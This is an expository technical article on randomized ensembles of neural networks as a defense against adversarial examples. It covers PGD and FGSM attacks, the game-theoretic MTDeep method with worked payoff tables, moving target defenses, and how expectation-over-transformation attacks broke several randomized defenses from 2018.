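# Randomized neural-network ensembles against adversarial examples, and how they were broken

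## Adversarial examples and the idea of answering with a random network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Spammers do much the same thing when they reword an email until it gets past a filter.

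One family of defenses against adversarial examples uses randomized ensembles. The defender keeps a pool of networks and draws one at random, with fixed probabilities, to answer each query, so an attacker preparing an input cannot know which network it has to fool. The idea has a clean justification in game theory, but attackers have broken many of the defenses based on it.

### Building an adversarial example

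Measuring a defense requires a numerical limit on how much an attacker may change an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, allows the attacker any changed input $x'$ whose distance from the original input $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget. For images, the usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit. But a defense that fails within the limit will almost certainly also fail against attackers who are not bound by it.

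Within the budget, the attacker looks for the input on which the network does worst. The network's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the true label is $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attack holds the weights still and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, does this in small repeated steps:

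$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction that raises the loss, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ holds the allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps and stays there.

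An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$, which is enough to defeat an undefended network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM cut that to 6.4%. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that an attacker using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD.

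The same paper turned the attack into a defense, adversarial training. At each training step PGD first looks for the worst allowed change to each image, and the weights then move to reduce the loss on the changed images. Formally, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary training had reached 95.2% with the same kind of network. Under a budget of 8, FGSM brought the defended network down to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. These are figures from 2017, but the falling sequence illustrates something general about how the field keeps score.

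Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried on it, or the expected share if the defense is randomized. Defenders care about adversarial risk, the error rate when the attacker finds the worst allowed change to every input, but this usually can't be computed exactly. Since a better attack can only lower robust accuracy, the reported figure is an upper bound on accuracy under those worst changes, and a weak attack makes the defense look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues observe that the evaluations of most published defenses soon turn out to be faulty. They recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defense.

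### What the attacker may know

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The black-box attacker is weaker but can still succeed, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and fed the results to the original, the original's accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack.

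Security researchers prefer to assume the stronger opponent. They follow a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a small secret key. Carlini and colleagues require that any such secret be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by sending queries. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Randomness drawn fresh for each query meets both requirements, as long as the defense does not also depend on hiding the probabilities.

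A white-box attacker facing a randomized ensemble knows every network in the pool, including its weights, and the probability that the defender will draw each one. The attacker doesn't know only which network the defender has drawn this time.

### Matching pennies

The game of matching pennies shows why such a small secret can be worth something. Two players each lay down a penny at the same moment, heads or tails up. The first player takes both coins if they match, and the second takes both if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

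If the second player always plays heads, an opponent who notices will play heads too and win every round. Any fixed choice, or pure strategy, loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Now suppose the second player chooses heads with probability $p$. The opponent wins a share $p$ of the rounds by playing heads and $1-p$ by playing tails, so an opponent who knows $p$ can win the larger share. That share is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where the opponent wins half the rounds whatever they do. The second player could even announce that they will flip a fair coin, without doing any worse, as long as they hide the result. A random choice with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy.

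The defender of a randomized ensemble is like the second player, choosing a network instead of a side of the coin, while the attacker tries to match the choice. The defender should choose each network with equal probability only if the networks are equally hard to fool. Suppose an attack aimed at network A always works if A answers, an attack aimed at network B works half the time if B answers, and an attack aimed at the wrong network never works. The defender should then choose A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. An attack aimed at A succeeds with probability 1/3, and an attack aimed at B succeeds with probability 1/2 × 2/3, which is also 1/3. If the defender always used B, the attacker would succeed half the time, so adding the weaker network helps because the attacker has to guess which network will answer.

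In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) modeled the contest between an attacker and a learner with several classifiers as a zero-sum game of this sort. They looked for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, and argued that the attacker may need to randomize as well. In matching pennies, for example, a first player who always plays heads will soon lose to an opponent who plays tails. An attacker who already knows the defender's probabilities doesn't need to randomize and can pick the single input most likely to succeed.

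### Three designs

People often use the word "ensemble" for quite different defenses, and the differences decide which attacks apply.

In a randomized ensemble, one network answers each query and chance decides which. The networks themselves stay fixed.

An averaged ensemble runs all its networks on every query and combines their outputs by averaging or by a vote. Once trained, it is deterministic. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, make this point about random forests, which are collections of decision trees grown on random samples of the data. The finished forest always gives the same answer to the same input. An averaged ensemble is therefore a pure strategy in the game, however many networks it contains, and a white-box attacker can treat it as one large model and attack the combined output.

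A random-transformation defense uses a single network and randomly alters its input or internal activations on each query. The defender might resize the image to a random size, pad it randomly with zeros, crop it or add noise to the pixels. The attacker knows the network and the distribution of alterations but not which one will come next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three defenses that randomize the input. Randomness helped against attackers unaware of the defense, but white-box attacks, including one that averages over the random draws, defeated all three. More randomness did force the attacker to take more steps or make larger changes to the input.

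These categories overlap somewhat. Yang and Chen propose drawing a random subset of trees for each query and combining their votes, which is a randomized ensemble whose members are small voting groups. One can also view a random-transformation defense as a randomized ensemble with one member for each possible alteration, all sharing the same weights. This similarity is why an attack developed against one design can work against the other.

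### One success in M

The hope behind the randomized ensemble is easy to write down. Let the pool hold $M$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$, and let the defender draw network $i$ with probability $p_i$. A changed input $x'$ succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x') \neq y]$$

which is the total probability of the networks it fools. (The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the network errs and 0 when it does not.) If the networks are equally likely and the input fools exactly one, the attack works once in $M$ queries on average. With ten networks, a certain success becomes a 10% chance, and this holds even if every one of the ten would be helpless alone. The defender pays for it on ordinary inputs, where accuracy is the weighted average of the members' accuracies and so falls below that of the best member unless all are equally good.

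The defense depends on no single input fooling several of the networks. An input that fools $k$ of the $M$ networks succeeds with probability $k/M$, so choosing a network at random gives no protection against an input that fools all of them.

Different models need not have different weaknesses, because models that learn the same task from the same data tend to rely on the same clues. Yang and Chen trained a random forest of 100 trees on a spam data set with 57 features, such as how often an email contains the word "remove" or a dollar sign. Nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. In a smaller example with three trees, a spammer gets past one tree by cutting the dollar signs, and past at least two by also using fewer capital letters. These spam filters are much simpler than image networks, but the same concern applies to both.

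### From spam filters to moving targets

An early version of the idea also came from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) worked with SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules and rejects an email when the total is too high. They computed 100 different sets of weights for the rules, and the filter picked one uniformly at random. They assumed, as in the modern white-box setting, that the spammer knew all 100 sets and their probabilities but not which set the filter picked.

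When spammers changed nothing, the filters missed 0.97% of spam on average. When spammers knew which weights were in use and adapted to them, the figure rose to 19.55%. Hiding the choice of weights lowered it to 11.21% without changing the share of legitimate mail that the filters blocked. The emails were real, but Biggio and colleagues simulated the spammers' changes by assuming that a spammer could lower the score of any rule, with a penalty equal to the reduction.

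The result depends on that cost more than it first appears. In the paper's example, a spammer gains 5 if an email gets through. Getting past one decision boundary costs 3, getting past a second, stricter one costs 6, and the filter uses each half the time. A spammer who knows that the first boundary is in use can get past it and come out 2 ahead. One who doesn't know which is in use would expect to gain only 2.5 from the same change, less than its cost of 3, and so gives up. A perturbation budget removes this deterrent, because changes within the budget cost the attacker nothing. An attacker with a budget of 3 would attack anyway and succeed half the time, and one with a budget of 6 would cross both boundaries and always succeed. The spam-filtering result therefore applies only in part to image networks.

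The idea also has roots in computer security. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued that computers were too much alike and proposed randomizing software without changing its specified behaviour. By the 2010s, the broader strategy of constantly changing a system to thwart attackers was called "moving target defense", and the US government's cybersecurity research plan of December 2011 listed it as a theme. In their survey of the field, *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho and colleagues (2019) compare it to the shell game, in which the operator moves three cups until the player loses track of the pea.

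Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, applied the strategy to classifiers. They randomly split the data's features into separate groups, trained one classifier on each group and switched between them. In their model, switching uniformly at random is the best policy if the classifiers are equally good or the attacker adapts well. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied choosing a classifier at random for each input and asked how well an attacker could reconstruct the defender's rule by watching its answers. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability $p$, the attacker's best reconstruction has an error rate of $\Delta \min\{p, 1-p\}$. A fair coin flip, as in matching pennies, maximizes this rate at $\Delta/2$.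 In their spam experiments, the benefit faded as the defender trained on more data, because the two well-trained classifiers agreed more often.

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) applied moving target defense to deep image networks in *MTDeep*. They assumed an attacker who knows the networks in the pool and can work out the switching probabilities by probing the system. They found that drawing uniformly from the pool could be less secure than using a single network.

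## MTDeep: choosing the network by solving a game

A uniform draw doesn't account for information such as which networks are weak and which attacks carry over from one network to another. Sengupta and colleagues designed MTDeep to use this information. Before the system goes online, the defender runs every known attack against every network in the pool and records how often it succeeds. These success rates become the payoffs of a game, and solving the game gives the probability of drawing each network.

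### Two kinds of user

The defender chooses a network from the pool. The other player is a user of the system, who may be legitimate or an adversary. A legitimate user can only send an ordinary image, while an adversary chooses from a set of attacks. Since the adversary knows every network in the pool, Sengupta and colleagues build this set by creating attacks against each network in turn.

When network $n$ answers a legitimate user, the defender and the user each receive a payoff of $a_n$, the percentage of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. When it answers an adversary using attack $u$, the adversary receives the fooling rate $e_{n,u}$, which is the percentage of images on which the attack fools the network, and the defender receives $100 - e_{n,u}$.

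The defender can't tell which kind of user has sent an image, but assigns a probability $\alpha$ to the user being an adversary. This uncertainty about the opponent's type makes the game Bayesian. The value of $\alpha$ determines how much accuracy on ordinary images the defender will give up for security. Sengupta's doctoral thesis, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings* (2020), argues that the right value depends on the application. Adversarial examples are a serious concern for a bank that reads amounts off cheques, but hardly one for a program that describes social media posts to people with impaired sight.

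### The attacker moves second

Players in matching pennies act simultaneously, but MTDeep's defender must deploy the system first, and an adversary can then learn the probabilities by probing it or watching its traffic. This makes it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The defender assumes that the adversary will know the probabilities and use the best available attack, so it chooses the probabilities that give the defender the best result once the adversary has responded.

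With $p_n$ for the probability of drawing network $n$, the defender's problem is

$$\max_{p,\,q}\; \sum_{n} p_n\Big[(1-\alpha)\,a_n + \alpha \sum_{u} q_u\,(100-e_{n,u})\Big]$$

where the probabilities $p_n$ add up to 1 and, for every attack $u$ on the menu,

$$0 \;\le\; v - \sum_n p_n\, e_{n,u} \;\le\; (1-q_u)\,B .$$

Here $q_u$ is 1 for the attack the adversary chooses and 0 for the others, $v$ is the adversary's payoff and $B$ is a very large number. The second line ensures that the adversary chooses an attack with the highest payoff. Its left-hand inequality keeps $v$ at least as high as the payoff from any available attack. For the chosen attack, the right-hand side is zero, so $v$ equals that attack's payoff.

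The products of $p_n$ and $q_u$ make this a mixed-integer quadratic program, which Sengupta solved with the Gurobi optimizer. Because the adversary's gain is the defender's loss, the problem can also be written more simply as a linear program. It maximizes $(1-\alpha)\sum_n p_n a_n + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the defender's accuracy under the worst attack, subject to $w \le \sum_n p_n(100-e_{n,u})$ for every attack $u$. When $\alpha = 1$, this has the same form as the two-network example in the previous section, with more networks and attacks.

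A correct solution with $\alpha = 1$ can never do worse than the best single network against the attacks included in the game, because putting all the probability on one network is always an option.

### The digits game by hand

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The pool held three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image in small patches; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no special structure for images; and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which reads the image as a sequence. The attacker could choose from three attacks, each made by FGSM against one of the networks with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The first three rows below give the fooling rates, in percent, that Sengupta and colleagues measured. The last two rows are calculated from them.

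| Who answers | Attack on CNN | Attack on MLP | Attack on HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 | 88.37 |
| MLP | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 | 98.04 |
| HRNN | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 | 90.35 |
| Uniform draw | 72.09 | 75.47 | 59.20 | 75.47 |
| MTDeep's draw | 70.84 | 70.84 | 70.80 | 70.84 |

A defender who expects only attacks and must use a single network should pick the CNN, and the attacker will succeed 88.4% of the time. Under a uniform draw the attacker does best with the attack on the MLP, which succeeds 75.5% of the time. MTDeep draws the CNN with probability 0.274, the MLP with probability 0.061 and the HRNN with probability 0.665. The attack on the CNN then succeeds with probability

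$$0.274 \times 88.37 + 0.061 \times 63.63 + 0.665 \times 64.28 \approx 70.8\%$$

and the other two attacks come out the same, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

No other probabilities do better against this set of attacks, because the attacker can also randomize. If it uses the attack on the CNN 62.8% of the time, the one on the MLP 21.7% and the one on the HRNN 15.5%, each of the three networks misclassifies about 70.8% of images, and so does any mixture of them.

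The HRNN gets two thirds of the draws, even though the CNN has the better worst case, because of how the attacks transfer. The attack on the CNN fools the other two networks about 64% of the time and the CNN itself even more often, while the attack on the HRNN has little effect on the CNN. The defender therefore relies mainly on the HRNN and uses the CNN often enough to make attacks aimed at the HRNN less effective. The MLP adds little, since the best mixture without it lets 71.3% of attacks through, only half a point more than with it.

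Most of the benefit comes from mixing networks at all. Going from the CNN alone to a uniform draw lowers the attacker's success rate by 12.9 percentage points, and solving the game lowers it by another 4.6. Much more is lost because attacks transfer between networks. If each attack fooled only the network it was made for, at the same rate as before, the best mixture would limit the attacker's success rate to 30.7%.

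Mixing lowers accuracy on ordinary images only slightly here, from 99.1% with the CNN alone to 98.8%. Shifting a little probability from the CNN to the HRNN lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points per unit of probability and raises accuracy under attack by 24.1 points per unit, so the defender should start mixing once about 1.6% of inputs come from attackers. If $\alpha$, the attackers' share of inputs, is smaller than that, the solution is to use the CNN every time.

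### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues proposed a number to measure how far the networks in a pool fail on different attacks. For each attack $u$, let $h_u$ be its fooling rate on the network that suffers most and $l_u$ its fooling rate on the one that suffers least. The pool's differential immunity is then

$$\delta = \min_{u}\; \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}$$

Each attack gets a score, and the pool's score is the lowest of them. A score near 1 is good. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero. If two attacks each affect all the networks equally, adding 1 to the numerator gives the more damaging attack a lower score.

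For the digits, the attack on the CNN has a highest fooling rate of 88.37 and a lowest of 63.63:

$$\frac{88.37 - 63.63 + 1}{88.37 + 1} = \frac{25.74}{89.37} \approx 0.29$$

The attack on the MLP scores 0.47 and the one on the HRNN 0.72, so the pool's immunity is 0.29, as reported.

When Sengupta and colleagues presented a revised version at the GameSec conference in 2019, they reported that higher immunity went with larger gains in security. The formula is only a rough guide to those gains because it uses the results of just two networks for each attack. If there are six networks and six attacks, and each attack always fools every network except one, a different one each time, then every attack gets a perfect score of 1. Yet the defender can do no better than choose a network uniformly at random and lose five times out of six. The score can also be too low. A weak attack that fools every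 network 10% of the time scores 1/11, or about 0.09, and lowers the whole pool's score to that figure even though it poses little threat. Solving the game takes the same measurements and directly gives the defender's expected payoff, which is the quantity that matters.

### Six networks for photographs

The second test used six well-known networks and photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Making a separate adversarial example for each photograph would have taken too long, so Sengupta and colleagues used universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns of small pixel changes that an attacker can add to almost any image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), patterns computed for two of the six networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, each changed the label on more than 90% of 50,000 photographs. In the game, the attacker could choose from one pattern per network, and no pattern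 changed any pixel by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

With $\alpha = 1$, MTDeep draws VGG-19 with probability 0.401, GoogLeNet with 0.241, ResNet-152 with 0.187 and CaffeNet with 0.171. It never draws VGG-F or VGG-16. The attacker's best pattern then reduces accuracy to about 42%. In the worst case, the best single network, VGG-19, has 22.2% accuracy, and a uniform draw over all six networks would have 35.4%. On unattacked images, the mixture has 91.7% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152 alone, which is a larger drop than for the digits.

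Sengupta and colleagues explain the choice by saying it leaves out the highly vulnerable networks. But the excluded VGG-16 has a worst-case fooling rate of 78.3%, compared with 77.8% for VGG-19, which stays in. CaffeNet also stays in, though it fares almost as badly as the excluded VGG-F. Another possible reason is that each excluded network is vulnerable to many of the same patterns as one that stays in. A pattern made for VGG-16 or VGG-19 fools the other about 73% of the time, and the same is true of VGG-F and CaffeNet. Patterns made for any of the other networks fool GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 only 39% to 51% of the time.

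The paper reports a differential immunity of 0.34 for this pool. Calculating it from the paper's fooling rates gives 0.40, with the pattern for GoogLeNet as the worst attack. One of the figures is probably a mistake, but both values are low.

The 42% also needs careful interpretation, because *Universal adversarial perturbations* counts an image as fooled if its label changes, even if the original label was wrong. A photograph that keeps the same wrong label after the attack therefore counts in the defender's favour. The attacker is also weak, because it must use the same pattern on every photograph and has only one pattern per network to choose from, although *Universal adversarial perturbations* points out that many exist for each network.

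### Mixing networks that already have a defense

Sengupta and colleagues recommend MTDeep as an addition to other defenses, and the first version of the paper tested it on adversarially trained networks. They retrained the three digit networks on FGSM examples. Alongside the three FGSM attacks, the menu now included a slower and stronger attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, run for 1,000 iterations. The fooling rates were as follows, in percent:

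| Who answers | FGSM on CNN | FGSM on MLP | FGSM on HRNN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| MLP | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.8 | 10.0 |
| HRNN | 4.1 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 40.0 |

The text of this first version gives an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the CNN alone. MTDeep can't do worse than the CNN if the game has been solved, since the defender could always use the CNN and get 20%. The 24% seems to be the error rate for a uniform draw, which errs on (20 + 10 + 40)/3 = 23.3% of images against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The sentence just before the 24% figure also states that a uniform draw does worse here than the CNN alone.

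The table implies a better result for MTDeep. The best mixture leaves out the HRNN and draws the CNN about 60% of the time and the MLP about 40%. The Carlini–Wagner attack and the FGSM attack on the HRNN then each succeed 16% of the time, and the other two attacks succeed less often. Solving the game would therefore have cut the error from 20% to 16%, while drawing uniformly would have raised it to 23%. The margin rests on little data, however, because Sengupta and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on only 20 images, and the CNN and the MLP differed by just two images under that attack.

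In these experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack far more than mixing networks did. It raised the CNN's accuracy against its own FGSM attack from 11.6% to 94.2%, while the best mixture of networks without adversarial training reached 29.2%. However, the adversarially trained networks had trained on exactly this kind of attack.

The GameSec version replaced the experiment, so it does not clarify what the 24% was. Its networks had gone through ensemble adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against other networks. The attacker could now choose FGSM, PGD or DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a network's nearest decision boundary. Alone, each network classified at most 4% of the attacked images correctly under the attack that hurt it most. Sengupta and colleagues report that mixing the networks raised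 this by 50.6 percentage points, by far their largest gain. They observed that the training had made the attacks transfer less well between networks and said they did not know why.

### What is missing from the menu

The payoffs are averages over a whole test set, so the adversary in the game effectively commits to one attack for every image. This assumption favors the defender, because a real white-box attacker can try all the attacks on private copies of the networks and send whichever works best on each image. Suppose one attack fools every network on the first of two images and none on the second, and another attack does the reverse. Both would have a fooling rate of 50% in the table, but an attacker who chooses separately for each image would always succeed. The 70.8% in the digits game is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with the same three attacks.

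A bigger problem is that every attack on the game's menu targets one network at a time. A white-box attacker could instead build a single perturbation against the whole pool, but the game doesn't include that option. Sengupta and colleagues claim protection only against a known set of attacks, so this omission doesn't contradict their result, but it does limit the result's value.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attacker finds a way to perturb the digits so that each of the three networks errs on 85% of them. The game gains a fourth column with 85 in every row. Whatever the probabilities are, this attack succeeds at a rate of

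$$85\,p_1 + 85\,p_2 + 85\,p_3 = 85\%$$

because the probabilities add up to 1.

| Defender's choice | Attacker's best rate, original menu | With the joint attack added |
|---|---|---|
| Always the CNN | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Uniform draw | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| MTDeep's draw | 70.8% | 85.0% |

MTDeep's advantage over the CNN falls from 17.5 points to 3.4, and its advantage over a uniform draw disappears. Solving the game again with the new column doesn't help, since no set of probabilities can get below 85%. The pool's differential immunity drops from 0.29 to 1/86, or about 0.01. The defender wouldn't see this in advance, because the old table would still show 70.8%.

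The 85% is invented, but the payoffs printed in Sengupta's thesis for the GameSec version of the digits game make it plausible. That game has nine attacks, with FGSM, DeepFool and PGD each aimed at each of the three networks. The FGSM attack on the CNN leaves the networks with accuracies of 20.4%, 10.3% and 27.2%, so it fools every network at least 72.8% of the time, though it was aimed at only one. Under the game's solution, the system is about 24% accurate. That is still better than using a single network, which PGD reduces to zero when aimed at it directly, but a perturbation designed to fool all three could well remove most of the gain.

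Sengupta and colleagues tried one attack on the whole system. They trained a surrogate model to imitate MTDeep's classifications of digits, attacked the surrogate and sent the results to MTDeep. MTDeep's accuracy was 8 points higher than under the best attack included in the game. But they note that the surrogate had only a limited number of samples to learn from, and a white-box attacker doesn't need a surrogate. Finding the best probabilities against an attacker who may use any input within the perturbation budget is a different and harder problem.

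### Larger pools and private networks

If a few known networks are too easy to attack together, a defender can use more networks and keep some of them hidden. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, proposed training a large pool of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and drawing one at random for each query. They assumed that the attacker gets a complete copy of one network from the pool, also drawn at random. With $M$ networks, the chance that the same one answers the attacker's input is $1/M$. Otherwise, the attack has to transfer to a different network.

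They also tried a version that needs only one trained network, adding a little random noise to its weights for each query. This improved accuracy under attack by as much as 74.2%, provided the attacker was looking for the smallest change that worked. Such a change puts the image barely on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary, and a small shift in the boundary can put it back on the right side. The thesis figures for DeepFool fit this explanation. DeepFool cut the accuracy of the digit network it targeted to below 4%, while the other two networks still got 83% to 99% of the same images right. But an attacker who is allowed changes up to a fixed size has no reason to stop at the boundary, and going further makes the change more likely to transfer. Zhou and colleagues accept that all such defenses fail as the allowed size grows.

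Their attacker is also much weaker than the one MTDeep faces. They acknowledge that the method depends on keeping part of the pool secret, whereas a white-box attacker would know all $M$ networks. Their experiments therefore measure how well attacks transfer from one network to others in the pool, but don't test how well a large randomized ensemble resists someone who attacks all of it.

Song, Yan and Tan criticized MTDeep in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Because MTDeep uses only three to six networks, all known to the attacker, they thought it quite possible to find one example that misleads every network. They were concerned with devices such as driver-assistance systems, where a manufacturer installs the same network in every car. An attacker can buy one car, extract the network and prepare adversarial examples that work on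 all the others.

In their solution, each device makes its own networks after it leaves the factory. When the computer is idle, it takes the factory network, randomly changes its weights and retrains the result. It repeats this several times to produce a set of "forks". Starting from the factory network makes training up to four times faster than starting from scratch. In tests on digits, small photographs and German road signs, adversarial examples made for the factory network fooled a new network 7% to 17% of the time.

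The device then runs an image through the forks and takes the majority answer. If the forks disagree too much, it treats the image as an attack and can ask a person to check it. MTDeep can't detect attacks this way, because it runs only one network on each image. Running many networks is slow on a small computer, so the device runs the forks one after another and stops once enough of them agree. Song and colleagues found that this cut the time per image by a factor of up to five.

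Despite the "moving target" name, this defense is an averaged ensemble with private weights. It doesn't pick a network at random for each image, and the same image gets the same answer until the networks are retrained. Its security depends on keeping the forks secret. Carlini and colleagues require that such a secret be easy to replace and that an attacker can't extract it through queries. Retraining meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because an attacker who can query a device may be able to train a surrogate on its answers. An attacker who has the factory network could also train their own forks in the same way and look for a change that fools most of them. The 7% to 17% figures come from examples aimed at the factory network alone, so they don't measure how well this attack would work.

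## Attacks that average over the defense's randomness

A white-box attacker can run a random-transformation defense on their own computer, and the only thing they don't know is the current random draw. Several of these defenses still did well when their designers tested them with PGD, because ordinary PGD works poorly against some kinds of randomness and the designers often ran it for too few steps. Attackers then averaged over the random draws, which removed most of the reported robustness.

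### Why a random gradient misleads PGD

If the defense alters the image at random, each PGD step follows a gradient computed for only one alteration. Changes that fool the network when the image is shifted left may fail when the next random draw shifts it right.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that brightening one pixel raises the loss at a rate of 3 under half of the defense's alterations and lowers it at a rate of 1 under the other half. On average the loss rises at a rate of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the pixel up in half of its steps and down in the other half, and makes no progress on average.

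Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call these stochastic gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They are one form of obfuscated gradients, which are useless to the attacker because of the defense's design, even though adversarial examples still exist. Other defenses obfuscate gradients by using a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

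A tester can often spot when a white-box attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A larger perturbation budget should make the attack succeed more often, and an unlimited one should make it succeed every time. If either doesn't happen, or if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack is probably failing in this way.

### Expectation over transformation

The remedy is to attack the average. Let $t$ be an alteration that the defense draws with probability $p_t$. The attacker looks for the input $x'$ within the budget that gives the highest expected loss. The probabilities don't depend on the image, so the attacker can differentiate the expected loss term by term:

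$$\nabla_{x'} \sum_t p_t\, L(\theta, t(x'), y) \;=\; \sum_t p_t\, \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, t(x'), y)$$

In other words, the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient. For a continuous range of alterations, such as added noise, an integral replaces the sum and the same result holds under mild conditions. The attacker usually can't go through every alteration, but can estimate the expected gradient from a random sample. This attack is expectation over transformation (EOT). Combined with PGD, it works as follows:

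1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw $m$ alterations from the same distribution that the defense uses.
3. Apply each one to the current image, run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels before the alteration.
4. Average the $m$ gradients, move each pixel by the step size in the direction of the average's sign, and bring the image back within the budget if necessary.
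5. Repeat from step 2 with fresh draws.

In the one-pixel example, an average of ten draws points the wrong way only if two or fewer of them point toward brightening. The pixel therefore moves in the right direction in about 94.5% of steps.

The attack computes one gradient for each sample at each step, so 1,000 steps with 30 samples per step take 30,000 gradients for each image. More samples make the estimate more accurate, but halving its random error takes four times as many. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner don't consider a defense more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

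An attacker facing a randomized ensemble doesn't need to sample networks, because averaging the gradients of all the networks, weighted by their selection probabilities, gives the exact gradient of the expected loss. However, raising the expected loss is a poor strategy against some small ensembles.

EOT began as a way to make adversarial examples work in the physical world, where an altered image often stopped fooling a network when photographed from a new angle or in different light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues treated these variations as random transformations and searched for a surface pattern that would fool the network across them. At each step, they averaged across 40 views of an object, reusing up to 80% of the views from the previous step to save time.

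They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make the network label it a rifle. The network labelled 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and 2 as a turtle. A baseball meant to be labelled an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly. The method generally needed larger changes to cover a wider range of transformations. Randomness could therefore still help a defender if it varies so widely that no change within the allowed size works against most of the variations.

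### Three random defenses from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Three of the six used randomness.

Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a frame of zeros 331 pixels square. This gives 12,528 possible alterations. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of these and left the network with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They thought an attack on a much larger set would be computationally impossible. But EOT draws a fresh sample at each step, so it doesn't have to try all 12,528. With a perturbation limit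 of 0.031 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255, it reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

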